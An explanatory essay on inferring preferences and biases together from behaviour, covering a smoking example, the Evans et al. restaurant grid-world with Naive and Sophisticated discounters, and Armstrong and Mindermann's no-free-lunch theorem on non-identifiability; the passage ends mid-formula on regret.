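# Separating biases from preferences: short bias lists and the non-identifiability they hide

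## What it means to infer preferences and biases together

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, and social networks do it when they choose which stories to show a user based on the user's past clicks. Machine learning researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined it as extracting a reward function, a numerical description of what the agent wants, from observed optimal behaviour. But people do not behave optimally. They hold false beliefs, put things off and give in to temptations they had planned to resist, and a method that assumes every choice is optimal will misclassify those lapses as preferences. Some researchers therefore try to infer preferences and biases together from the same behaviour.

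### The smoker who wants to quit

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who sees only the smoking has at least two explanations. The person may like smoking enough to accept the harm to their health, or they may give in to temptation even though at other times they would rather not smoke. Both explanations predict that the person will keep smoking every day, but they differ on what would help. Cheaper cigarettes would benefit someone who accepts the harm but would be bad for someone who would rather not smoke.

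Such smokers are common. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) estimates from survey data that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit and about half had tried within the year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion puts the age-adjusted success rate for 2024 at 11.4%.

A smoker's stated wish to quit does not settle what the smoker prefers. Such wishes are self-reported, and VanFrank and colleagues warn that respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable. Saying "I want to quit" is also behavior, just as smoking is, so an observer who trusts the statement over the smoking has already assumed that the smoking is the mistake.

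Economists have run into the same ambiguity with real data. In the "rational addiction" model that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, smokers foresee the harm and the growing habit, and smoke because the pleasure outweighs them. The main evidence for the model was that smokers respond to future prices. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) tested this with cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect, and found that consumption fell after the announcement. The paper then presented a second model, in which smokers give extra weight to the present and fail to carry out their plans. This model predicted much the same response to future prices, and the paper's data could not distinguish the two.

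The two models led to very different policy advice. If smokers are rational addicts, the best tax covers only the harm they do to others. In the second model, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack, a hundred times their figure for the harm to others. Even modest inconsistency raised the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. Piccoli and Tiezzi later pointed out that the standard demand equation in this literature cannot separate how heavily smokers discount the near future from how heavily they discount the distant one.

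### Planners and reward functions

Stating the ambiguity exactly requires three terms. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing outside the office with a packet of cigarettes in hand. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as lighting a cigarette or going back inside. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the observer knows the whole policy, because that is the most anyone could learn by watching the agent.

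The policy comes from a reward function and a planner, neither of which anyone observes. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each state and action, and formally represents the agent's preferences. The *planner* p is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Together they form a *planner-reward pair*, written (p, R), which is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. A *bias* is a systematic departure of the planner from choosing what best serves the reward function. Undervaluing next year's health whenever a cigarette is within reach is a bias, but fumbling with the lighter is not, because it is an accident.

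In the smoker example, with invented numbers, lighting up gives a pleasure worth 4 now and causes some harm later, while abstaining is worth 0. Under one reward function the later harm is mild, at −3, and under the other it is severe, at −10. A patient planner, which weighs now and later equally, smokes under the first reward function because it values smoking at 4 − 3 = 1. A present-biased planner, which counts later harm at three tenths of its size, smokes under the second because it values smoking at 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.

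Real people do not do the same thing every time, so most models have the planner produce probabilities. The standard choice is the softmax rule, also known as noisy or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

EU(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s, that is, the reward the agent expects now and later, and α sets how reliably it picks the better option. At α = 0 it chooses at random. As α grows, it approaches an agent that always takes the best action. With α = 1, the four combinations of planner and reward function give these chances of lighting up on any one occasion:

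| | Mild later harm (3) | Severe later harm (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient planner | 73% | 0.2% |
| Present-biased planner | 96% | 73% |

### Running the planner backwards

Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which pair produced them. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(p, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | p, R) × P(p, R)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that the pair would produce these actions. The table gives this probability for a single cigarette. The second factor is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the pair before seeing any actions.

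If the observer allows only the patient planner, one cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of the mild harm by almost 300, and the observer concludes that this person, on balance, wants to smoke. If the observer allows only the present-biased planner and sees the person smoke on 73% of many occasions, the evidence favours the severe harm, because the mild harm would have led to smoking on 96%. The observer then concludes that the person would be better off, by their own standards, not smoking. Both conclusions can come from the same record of behaviour. An observer who allows both planners finds two cells of the table that fit this record equally well, and the odds between those cells stay at their prior value however long the record grows.

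A prior of zero is more drastic. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no amount of data can bring an excluded planner back, even if it is the one that the person really has. The set of planners with a prior above zero is what the rest of this discussion means by a *bias list*. Nor can an observer avoid the issue by declining to take a view on planners. To find how well a reward function alone explains a policy, one has to average over the planners that might have been at work:

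P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this quantity is undefined until somebody supplies P(p).

### Why random error cannot stand in for a bias

The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but its noise can't replace a list of biases. For any α above zero, a softmax agent chooses an option it values more more often than one it values less. An agent who would rather abstain will therefore sometimes smoke, but less often than it abstains.

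Suppose a person values abstaining more than smoking but smokes every day for thirty days, with one decision a day. Given that preference, each cigarette has a probability of at most one half, and gets near one half only when α is close to zero. Thirty in a row then have a probability below one in a billion. If the person instead valued smoking more and α were high, the same thirty cigarettes would be close to certain. The observer therefore becomes surer of the wrong preference with each day of data. Lowering α to allow for the lapses creates another problem. A single α applies to all of the person's choices, so the sensible ones also look nearly random, and the observer can no longer learn much from them. Modeling the person as a present-biased planner accounts for all thirty cigarettes without treating them as a run of unlikely errors.

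Armstrong and Mindermann grant that noisy rationality improves the fit to various data sets on human behaviour. This helps with prediction, but a model can predict the smoker's next cigarette very well and still infer the opposite of what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy made reward inference so much worse than modelling the bias correctly that it could be better to skip the inference and keep the prior.

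The shortcut is still in use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models on people's judgements of their answers, describes methods that fit one global rationality parameter to account for systematic bias. Other methods vary the parameter with the scenario. The paper objects that these give less weight to every response in a scenario prone to bias, including responses from people who avoided the bias.

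### Three sources of ambiguity

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a stated kind would determine it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat identification as a problem of inverting a function. An agent's discount factor, its rewards and the transition probabilities of its world together determine its policy, but without further restrictions the policy does not determine them. With ten states and two actions, a policy supplies 10 independent numbers, against 211 unknowns by their count. Choice probabilities determine only the differences in value between actions. In the smoker's case, we can calculate the net value of 1 from the 73%, but not whether it came from 4 − 3 or from 4 − 0.3 × 10.

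A reward function can fail to be identifiable for three reasons, two of which do little harm here. One of these two is the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which choices are best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting in dollars or in cents.

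An agent's preferences can also be ambiguous because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Someone who always walks straight to one corner of a maze may also care about a spot along the way, and an experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can recover the rewards as precisely as desired in a small number of trials, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Their proof assumes that the agent plans optimally.

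Dropping that assumption introduces a third source of ambiguity, unknown rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann added to the other two. Data from more environments does not necessarily remove it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one simple bias, watching a person's choices never changes the odds that the person is biased.

New kinds of data can still separate particular planners. Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, followed 397 smokers for twelve weeks. They asked how much the smokers valued being paid to abstain in future weeks, and compared the answers with what the smokers did when those weeks came. The smokers overestimated their own future abstinence by more than 100%, which is hard to reconcile with a rational addict who predicts their own behaviour correctly. From this comparison the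 researchers estimated how strongly each smoker favoured the present and how aware each was of doing so.

The inference worked because the researchers had named the candidate biases beforehand: favouring the present, failing to foresee that one will do so, and expecting future cravings to resemble today's. They put the cost of continued smoking at about $400 a week, judged by the smokers' own long-run preferences. Using those preferences as the standard is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a view about what counts as a want and what counts as an error that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Someone could instead hold that smoking is what the smoker really wants and the long-run plan is the mistake. Most people would find this less plausible, but the list of candidate biases had ruled it out before any smoker enrolled.

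Far stranger readings also fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, observe that a person who pursues some reward behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite reward and does their best to minimise it. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove in a no-free-lunch theorem that any reward function is compatible with any policy under some planner.

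Designers of working models leave out most of these readings. Evans and colleagues, for instance, allowed agents that do not discount the future, agents that discount it without foreseeing the effect on their later choices, and agents that do foresee that effect. They also kept each numerical quantity, including the rewards, within fixed bounds, so the list of biases was not the only restriction. When such a model infers that the smoker wants to quit, how much of that conclusion comes from the data, and how much from the bias list?

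## Grid-world simulations: how a short list of biases yields an answer

Evans and colleagues tried their method on simulated agents looking for somewhere to eat. An agent walks through a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2.

Most of the argument depends on two walks. Alice sets off on the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe, but turns left at the donut shop D2 and eats there. Her walk looks like a mistake whichever place she prefers, because someone who wanted the cafe would have kept going and someone who wanted a donut would have gone to D1. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

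Evans and colleagues use temptation to explain both walks. When Alice sets off, she would rather eat at the cafe, but she does not foresee how hard a donut will be to resist at close range. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she keeps her distance. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin would call Alice a Naive agent and Beth a Sophisticated one.

### How Naive and Sophisticated agents plan

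Both agents discount the future hyperbolically. They value a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full size, where the constant k sets how strongly they favour the present. With k = 1, delaying a reward from now to the next step halves its value, whereas delaying it from seven steps away to eight reduces its value by only a ninth.

Preferences can therefore reverse as a reward comes closer. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues give the example of a choice between $70 after seven days and $80 after eight. Today, with k = 1, the two sums are worth $8.75 and $8.89, so the agent plans to wait for the $80. On the seventh day they are worth $70 and $40, and the agent takes the $70. An exponential discounter would never switch, because it takes off the same fraction for every day of delay, which keeps the ratio between the two values constant.

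A discount curve does not determine how an agent plans a whole walk. The agent also has to predict what it will do at later corners, and this prediction enters the choice rule:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first line is the softmax rule again, with C(a; s, d) as the probability of taking action a in state s. U is the reward function, which the paper calls a utility function. The delay d is the number of steps ahead the action lies, starting at 0 for the step the agent is about to take. The second line adds the discounted reward of an action to the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there.

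The two types differ only in how they predict a′:

Naive: a′ ~ C(s′, d + 1)

Sophisticated: a′ ~ C(s′, 0)

The Naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh rewards as it does now, from a distance. The Sophisticated agent predicts its later choices with the delay d reset to 0, so it expects its later self to treat the next step as immediate. Since every agent actually chooses at d = 0, the Sophisticated agent predicts itself correctly and the Naive agent does not. The third type does not discount at all (k = 0), so both methods of prediction give the same result.

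### The temptation in numbers

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a single step later. This lets the model represent places that are especially tempting at short range. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that k = 1 and that a donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 one step later. The cafe gives −10 on arrival and 20 one step later. Without discounting, the donut comes to 0 and the cafe to 10. D2 is three steps from the start, the cafe is five, and the short route to the cafe passes D2. Leaving random noise aside, the discounted values change along the way:

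| Position | Donut Store D2 | Vegetarian Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Start (store 3 steps off, cafe 5) | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 | −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19 |
| One step on (store 2, cafe 4) | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | −10/5 + 20/6 = 1.33 |
| Two steps on (store 1, cafe 3) | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 | −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.50 |

The agent first heads for the cafe. One step from the store, its ranking of the two reverses and it goes into the store, though its reward function has not changed.

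At the start, the Naive agent uses the numbers in the top row to evaluate the moment when it will stand beside the store. It expects to walk on, so it values the short route at 1.19. The Sophisticated agent uses the bottom row and expects to go in, so it values the short route at only 0.50. If there is also a detour that reaches the cafe in seven steps without passing D2, that detour is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97, and the Sophisticated agent takes it. If D1 lies two steps from the start in another direction, it is worth 0.83. Without the detour, a Sophisticated agent would therefore go straight to D1, as Evans and colleagues say Beth might, even though it would rather avoid D1.

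### Three inferences

To run the model backwards, Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five unknowns:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Five quantities describe the agent: its beliefs about the state of the world, its reward function U, its type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), its discount strength and its noise parameter. In a planner-reward pair, U is the reward function and the other four make up the planner. The prior treats the five as independent and spreads probability evenly over a bounded interval for each. A computer program divides the continuous quantities into a grid of values and scores every combination against the agent's observed walk, which is feasible because there are few combinations.

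In the first inference, Evans and colleagues assume that Alice knows which restaurants are open and that D1 and D2 are identical. Under these assumptions, the model implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, since she set off towards it, but not much more, since she gave in.

This range is narrow with the illustrative numbers. If D1 stays two steps from the start and only the cafe's later reward varies, a Naive agent sets off for the cafe instead of D1 only when that reward is above 17.5, and gives in at D2 only when the reward is below about 20.8.

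That range holds only for k = 1. With k = 0.5, the same walk requires a later reward between about 15.4 and 17, which does not overlap with the first range. An agent who discounts less steeply and likes the cafe somewhat less therefore takes the same route as Alice. Both of these Naive agents prefer the cafe in total, so within this part of the list the model can recover the ranking, but not the strength of the preference unless k is given.

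For the second inference, Evans and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows everything. They suppose that the Noodle Shop is closed and that Beth may not know it. She may then have taken the long walk to avoid temptation, because her choices were noisy, or because she was heading for noodles and settled for the cafe. If she firmly believed the Noodle Shop was open, her walk fits best with a strong liking for noodles. If she did not believe it was open, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles, because any degree of liking fits it equally well.

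Temptation explains Beth's walk only if she cared a moderate amount about the cafe. She would have gone directly to a Donut Store if she cared little for it, and would not have needed the detour if she cared a great deal. With a later reward of 30 in the example above, the cafe would be worth 3.50 to her one step from D2, against 1.67 for the donut. The model therefore infers combinations in which the cafe's reward and the discount strength balance each other.

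When the model allowed for ignorance, temptation was no longer the best explanation of either walk. Evans and colleagues compared how probable each walk was under each explanation, averaging over the remaining unknowns. False beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking D2 better than D1, made the walks more probable than time inconsistency did. This is because temptation produces these walks only for a narrow range of rewards, so most tempted agents in the model would have walked differently.

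The bounds of the prior therefore matter too. In the illustration, the range from 17.5 to 20.8 covers about 8% of a uniform prior from 0 to 40, but only about 3% of one from 0 to 100. Pure noise fits the walk equally badly at every value, so widening the prior would weaken the temptation explanation relative to noise, even if the designer added or removed no biases.

The third inference uses three episodes in which the same agent chooses a Donut Store twice and takes Beth's route to the cafe once. The model still assigned probability 0.59 (95% confidence interval ±0.05) to the agent preferring the cafe. Temptation can explain the two donut choices, but an agent that preferred donuts would have little reason to take a long walk to the cafe.

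A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred the opposite, that the agent preferred donuts, and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. This made its predictions of future choices vague. Both versions were given the same three episodes, so the reversal came from their different lists of planners.

Still, a probability of 0.59 amounts to odds of only about 1.4 to 1. It also depends on the prior for noise. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability of a preference for the cafe rose. Even with three agent types and a handful of restaurants, several combinations of preferences and errors remained plausible. Evans and colleagues accept this, and regard tracking the remaining uncertainty as part of what the method is for.

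### What the restrictions rule out

All three agent types evaluate actions by looking ahead to the rewards, even if they predict their own future behavior badly. None of the three represents someone who turns into D2 out of habit, after going there every day for a year. The model can only fit that person's behavior as temptation, a fondness for donuts or noise.

The list also leaves out rival accounts of temptation. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as two interacting systems that have different reward functions, discount the future differently, or both. Their conflict also produces time-inconsistent behaviour. If their reward functions differ, whether Alice prefers the cafe depends on which system's reward function we treat as her preferences.

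Completing the list by working through a catalogue would be hard. The essay *What are biases anyway* describes an attempt to construct toy agents with preferences and biases. There were many ways to do this, none of them very general, because "bias" covers several different kinds of mathematical object.

The list includes false beliefs, but in the restaurant examples these only concern whether a shop is open, even though p(s) in the formal definition could cover any fact about the world. Alice might instead think that D2 has started selling salads, or Beth might have heard that the short route has become dangerous. The model includes neither possibility. The agents also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the list leaves out someone who sees a "closed" sign and refuses to believe it.

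The model assumes that only restaurants give rewards, which excludes the possibility that Beth simply likes walking. In the illustration, an agent that does not discount and gains even 0.1 from each step would choose the seven-step route to the cafe over the five-step one, although it has no bias and no temptation to avoid. Adding that reward to the model would create a rival explanation of Beth's walk without changing the list of planners. Identifying temptation here therefore requires a short list of possible sources of reward as well as a short list of biases.

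The model fixes the reward at each restaurant, so it also excludes a wish for variety. Its agent values a cafe meal the same whether or not it ate there yesterday. Someone who gets bored might well choose donuts twice and the cafe once, without being tempted on any of the three occasions. People who looked at the same walks suggested both a wish for variety and enjoyment of the walk as explanations. Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, had already treated part of this problem. One chapter develops the models of false belief and time inconsistency that the restaurant model uses. Another, which the restaurant model does not use, infers preferences over combinations of goods, where the value of one thing can depend on what else the person has.

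Together, the restrictions on planners and rewards also keep out the degenerate pairs, which put the whole walk into one or the other.

Both the agent and the observer know the map. This rules out perhaps the most ordinary explanation of a long walk, which is that the walker did not know a shorter route. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the example of a visitor who walks around a big city for the first time, forgets where most of the restaurants were, and probably takes an inefficient route a few days later. If Beth could be that visitor, we could infer much less from her detour about her attitude to donuts.

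Independence of the priors is a weaker restriction than the others, since it gives no combination a probability of zero. But it leaves out any correlation between the components, such as wishful thinking. If people who crave noodles are more likely to believe that the Noodle Shop is open, then evidence of the craving should also count as evidence of the belief, even before anyone sees the walk. Independent priors can't represent this connection, or the possibility that people who love donuts are the ones who discount most steeply in front of a donut shop.

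### Adding other biases

Evans and colleagues regarded their first list as incomplete. Kumar (2016) describes a companion paper from late 2015, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. The paper added a procrastination problem, two kinds of short-sighted (myopic) agent, and agents that estimate the value of a plan by random simulation. According to Kumar, it showed that methods which assume optimal behaviour go wrong in these everyday situations, and that their mistakes can become arbitrarily large.

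The textbook works through a procrastination problem of this kind. An agent has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work has a utility of −1, and the reward arrives the day after the work and shrinks by 0.1 for each day the agent waits. With an initial reward of 4 and k = 2, both among the values the textbook's model considers, working on the first day is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, whereas planning to work the next day is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. A Naive agent therefore puts the work off, and does the same each day for the same reason until the last day, when it can no longer postpone the work.

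An observer who assumes the agent is optimal misreads its delay. With two days left, the textbook's optimal model assigns a probability near 1 to the agent not caring about the task, and 0.005 to it doing the work at the last minute. A model that also allows Naive discounting puts the chance of last-minute work at around 0.2. If the agent then does the work, the optimal model's estimate of the reward jumps and its estimate of the agent's noise becomes extremely high. The other model's reward estimate also rises, but its noise estimate barely changes.

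Myopic planning produces a different confusion. A *reward-myopic* agent chooses as if the world would end after a fixed number of steps. In the textbook's example, such an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One always yields chocolate, and the other yields either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent thinks the probability of champagne is 0.3. Champagne is worth 20, and the observer wants to know the value u of chocolate.

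Trying the unknown option on the first of N rounds costs little if many rounds remain, because a disappointed agent can return to chocolate. For an agent that plans optimally, the attempt is worth

0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × u(N − 1)

against uN for choosing chocolate throughout. An optimal agent that never tries the unknown option over ten rounds must therefore value chocolate at more than about 16.2. An agent that looks only one round ahead compares u with 0.3 × 20, so it stays with chocolate whenever u is above 6. The same refusal to explore could come from a patient chocolate lover or from a short-sighted person with a moderate liking for chocolate. In the textbook's simulations, the model that assumes optimality infers a higher value for chocolate as the number of rounds grows, while the model that allows myopia can attribute the lack of exploration to short-sightedness.

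Each example allows only one of the two biases, Naive discounting in the procrastination model and myopia in the chocolate model. Yet the textbook notes that the two kinds of agent are similar: both plan around short-term rewards, revise their plans at every step, and mispredict their later choices. It leaves as an exercise what an observer would infer about the chocolate if the agent might be a hyperbolic discounter instead.

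## The no-free-lunch theorem and what happens as the list grows

Adding a single bias to a model's list can undo an inference about an agent's preferences. In the restaurant example, Alice set off for the Vegetarian Cafe but ate at the donut shop D2. Suppose her reward function is either R, under which the cafe is worth more to her overall, or −R, which reverses the sign of every reward and makes the donut worth more. Suppose also that her planner is either near-optimal or Naive. The first two rows of the table give the probability of her walk for each combination. All the numbers in this example are invented.

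| Planner | Probability of the walk under R (cafe) | Probability of the walk under −R (donut) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Naive | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Habit | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A near-optimal walker rarely takes this path under either reward function, whereas a Naive walker who prefers the cafe takes it often. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the two planners and for the two reward functions, Bayes' rule gives

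P(R | walk) = (0.02 + 0.60) / (0.02 + 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.62 / 0.72 = 0.86

The observer is fairly confident that Alice prefers the cafe and gave in to temptation.

Suppose the designer adds the habit planner in the third row. Someone with this planner starts along a familiar route without thinking, and considers what she wants only when she passes a restaurant. If Alice used to eat at the cafe every day but now prefers donuts, she will often set off for the cafe and turn in at D2. Adding this planner lowers P(R) to 0.64 / 1.34 = 0.48, even though Alice's walk and the first two rows of the table are unchanged.

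Next, the designer adds the *negated planner* of each of the three. The negated planner of p, written −p, treats every reward function as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Someone with the negated near-optimal planner, for instance, works skilfully towards whatever she likes least. Adding the negated planners adds a copy of each row of the table with its two columns swapped. Both columns then add up to 1.34, so P(R) is exactly 0.50, as it would be whatever numbers the table held.

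More data of the same kind helps only the shortest list. If Alice takes the same walk five separate times, each probability in the table is raised to the fifth power, and all but the two entries of 0.60 become negligible.

| Planners on the list | P(R) after one walk | P(R) after five identical walks |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, Naive | 0.86 | over 0.999 |
| The same plus habit | 0.48 | about 0.50 |
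| All three plus their negated planners | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Temptation and habit tie only because of the numbers chosen. A designer who initially thought habit a tenth as likely as Naive planning would reach P(R) = 0.91 after five walks. If habit produced the walk with probability 0.50 instead of 0.60, further walks would slowly favour temptation. But a pair and its negation produce every walk with exactly the same probability, so a designer can break their tie only through the prior. If the list held the near-optimal and Naive planners and gave their negated planners 1% of the prior probability, P(R) would approach 0.99 as the walks accumulated and never pass it. That may be a sensible prior, but Alice's walks would provide no evidence for it.

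### What a new environment can separate

An experimenter could separate habit from temptation by closing the street where Alice's old route begins. A habitual walker who prefers donuts can then no longer follow her routine, so she has to think about where to go and will probably choose the nearer donut shop, D1. A Naive walker who prefers the cafe will look for another way there, and she will arrive if that way passes no donut shop. Suppose the Naive walker reaches the cafe with probability 0.80 and the habitual one with probability 0.05. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing Alice at the cafe makes temptation 16 times as likely as habit.

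The closed street does nothing to separate either explanation from its negation. Write p(R, M) for what a planner does with reward function R in environment M. For every environment,

−p(−R, M) = p(−(−R), M) = p(R, M)

The two minus signs cancel for any M, so a walker who prefers donuts and has the negated Naive planner also reaches the cafe with probability 0.80. She would behave the same way as her counterpart in any other street plan.

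Other ambiguities in reward inference do depend on the environment, which is why varying the environment removes them. When the observer knows the choice rule and the discount factor β, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the reward functions that remain indistinguishable from r in a single environment:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s), summed over all next states s′

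Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and h can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent loses h(s) for the state it is in and expects to gain the discounted h(s′) for the state it moves to. Over a whole walk, these losses and gains cancel except for the loss at the start, which no choice can alter, so they don't change the agent's behavior. But the cancellation depends on β and the transition probabilities, so the same amounts will generally change what the agent does in a second environment.

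*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward. It calls a pair of environments value-distinguishing if their transition probabilities and discount factors differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that still fits the behaviour in both. Amin and Singh reach a similar result for agents that plan optimally. Both results assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

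No method of analysis can reliably choose between two explanations that give the same probability to everything in the record. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for two possible worlds that generate the same archive of a person's history but differ in which action the person prefers. A procedure given only the archive names each action with some probability. These two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so in at least one world the procedure is right no more than half the time. The same argument applies to a longer archive from the same source.

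The paper lists three ways to tell such worlds apart: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Closing the street is an intervention, and it works for habit. Interventions fail for a negated pair, because it responds to every intervention as the original pair does. A declaration helps there only if the observer assumes it is reliable. If saying "I prefer the cafe" is just another action the planner selects, the negated planner of someone who prefers donuts also selects that sentence.

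### From a lookup table to a theorem

In a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem informally. He removed every practical obstacle by assuming that the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

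Christiano's explanation starts with accuracy, the usual measure of a model in machine learning. A perfectly accurate model of a person does exactly what the person would do, mistakes included. A system meant to make better decisions than the person must know which parts of the person's behaviour to discard. He therefore called the model of errors "the main affair" and saw no way to learn it by improving accuracy, because accuracy does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

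He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thought that writing down how people fall short of their goals would probably be as hard as writing a complete model of their behaviour. Asking what the human brain optimises would not help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's wants.

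Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal result about much the same situation in a 2018 NeurIPS paper. Their environment has a set of states, a finite number of actions, a fixed starting state and known transition probabilities. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy picks one action in each state. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies. The observer knows both the environment and the person's whole policy. Because a state can include everything that has happened so far, the setting also covers people who act on their memories.

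The first half of their Theorem 1 is:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

In Alice's case, R could be a reward function that rewards only the Noodle Shop, which she never went near. Paired with a planner that walks to D2 whatever the rewards are, it fits her walk perfectly.

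The second half of the theorem is true by definition: any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function. Knowing the whole policy therefore rules out no reward function, and rules out only the planners that never produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Here the person's behaviour is the fact, and the assumption is about the planner.

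The theorem guarantees only that each reward function has at least one planner that produces the observed behaviour. In fact, every reward function has the same number of such planners, so counting them gives an observer no reason to consider one reward function more probable than another. Suppose there are two reward functions, R and −R, and four policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Four of them assign Alice's policy to R, and four assign it to −R.

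If an observer gives all 16 planners the same prior probability, the observed policy has probability 1/4 under either reward function, so the posterior over reward functions equals the prior. The same holds for any finite number of reward functions and policies, because with m policies, one planner in m turns a given reward function into the observed policy. An observer can therefore learn about rewards from behaviour only by treating some planners as more probable than others.

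### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that can be built from any policy at all. The first uses the *indifferent planner* p_π, the one from the proof, and a reward of zero everywhere. The other two use a reward function R_π that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The *greedy planner* p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, without looking ahead, so with R_π it reproduces the policy. So does its negated planner with −R_π. The restaurant model of Evans and colleagues excludes all three:

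| Pair | What it implies about Alice | What excludes it from the restaurant model |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing and walks to D2 regardless | Every planner responds to rewards, and without any it moves at random |
| (p_g, R_π) | She wants each step for its own sake and never makes a mistake | Only restaurants give rewards |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She dislikes each step and always chooses the worst option | The softmax rule favours options with higher expected utility |

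These readings have very different consequences for anyone who wants to help Alice. Under the first two pairs, she loses nothing by acting as she does, because in the first nothing matters to her and in the second she gets the most she could at every step. Under the third, she does as badly as possible at every step, so a helper should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

Only the restriction on rewards rules out the second reading. The bias list allows it, because Evans and colleagues include a patient, near-optimal planner, which would also reproduce Alice's walk if the reward were 0 for each step she took and −1 for any other.

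For negated planners it is the other way round. They need no strange rewards, since −U can be a perfectly ordinary preference for donuts over vegetarian food. The only thing that keeps them out is the sign of α in the softmax rule. A negative α would make the agent favour options with lower expected utility, and then

exp((−α) × (−EU)) = exp(α × EU)

So an agent with −α and −U chooses with the same probabilities as one with α and U. Evans and colleagues allow no negative values of α. If they had used a prior symmetric around zero for both α and the rewards, their model would have given every reward function and its negative the same probability, however many walks it was given.

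### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

A helper who doesn't know what Alice wants might still look for a course of action that is acceptable either way. Armstrong and Mindermann use the idea of regret to show how far this can go. If V_R^π is the total reward that a helper can expect to collect for Alice by following policy π, and V_R^* is the most that any policy could collect, the regret is

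Reg(π, R) = V_R^* − V_R^π

For every policy π the helper might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

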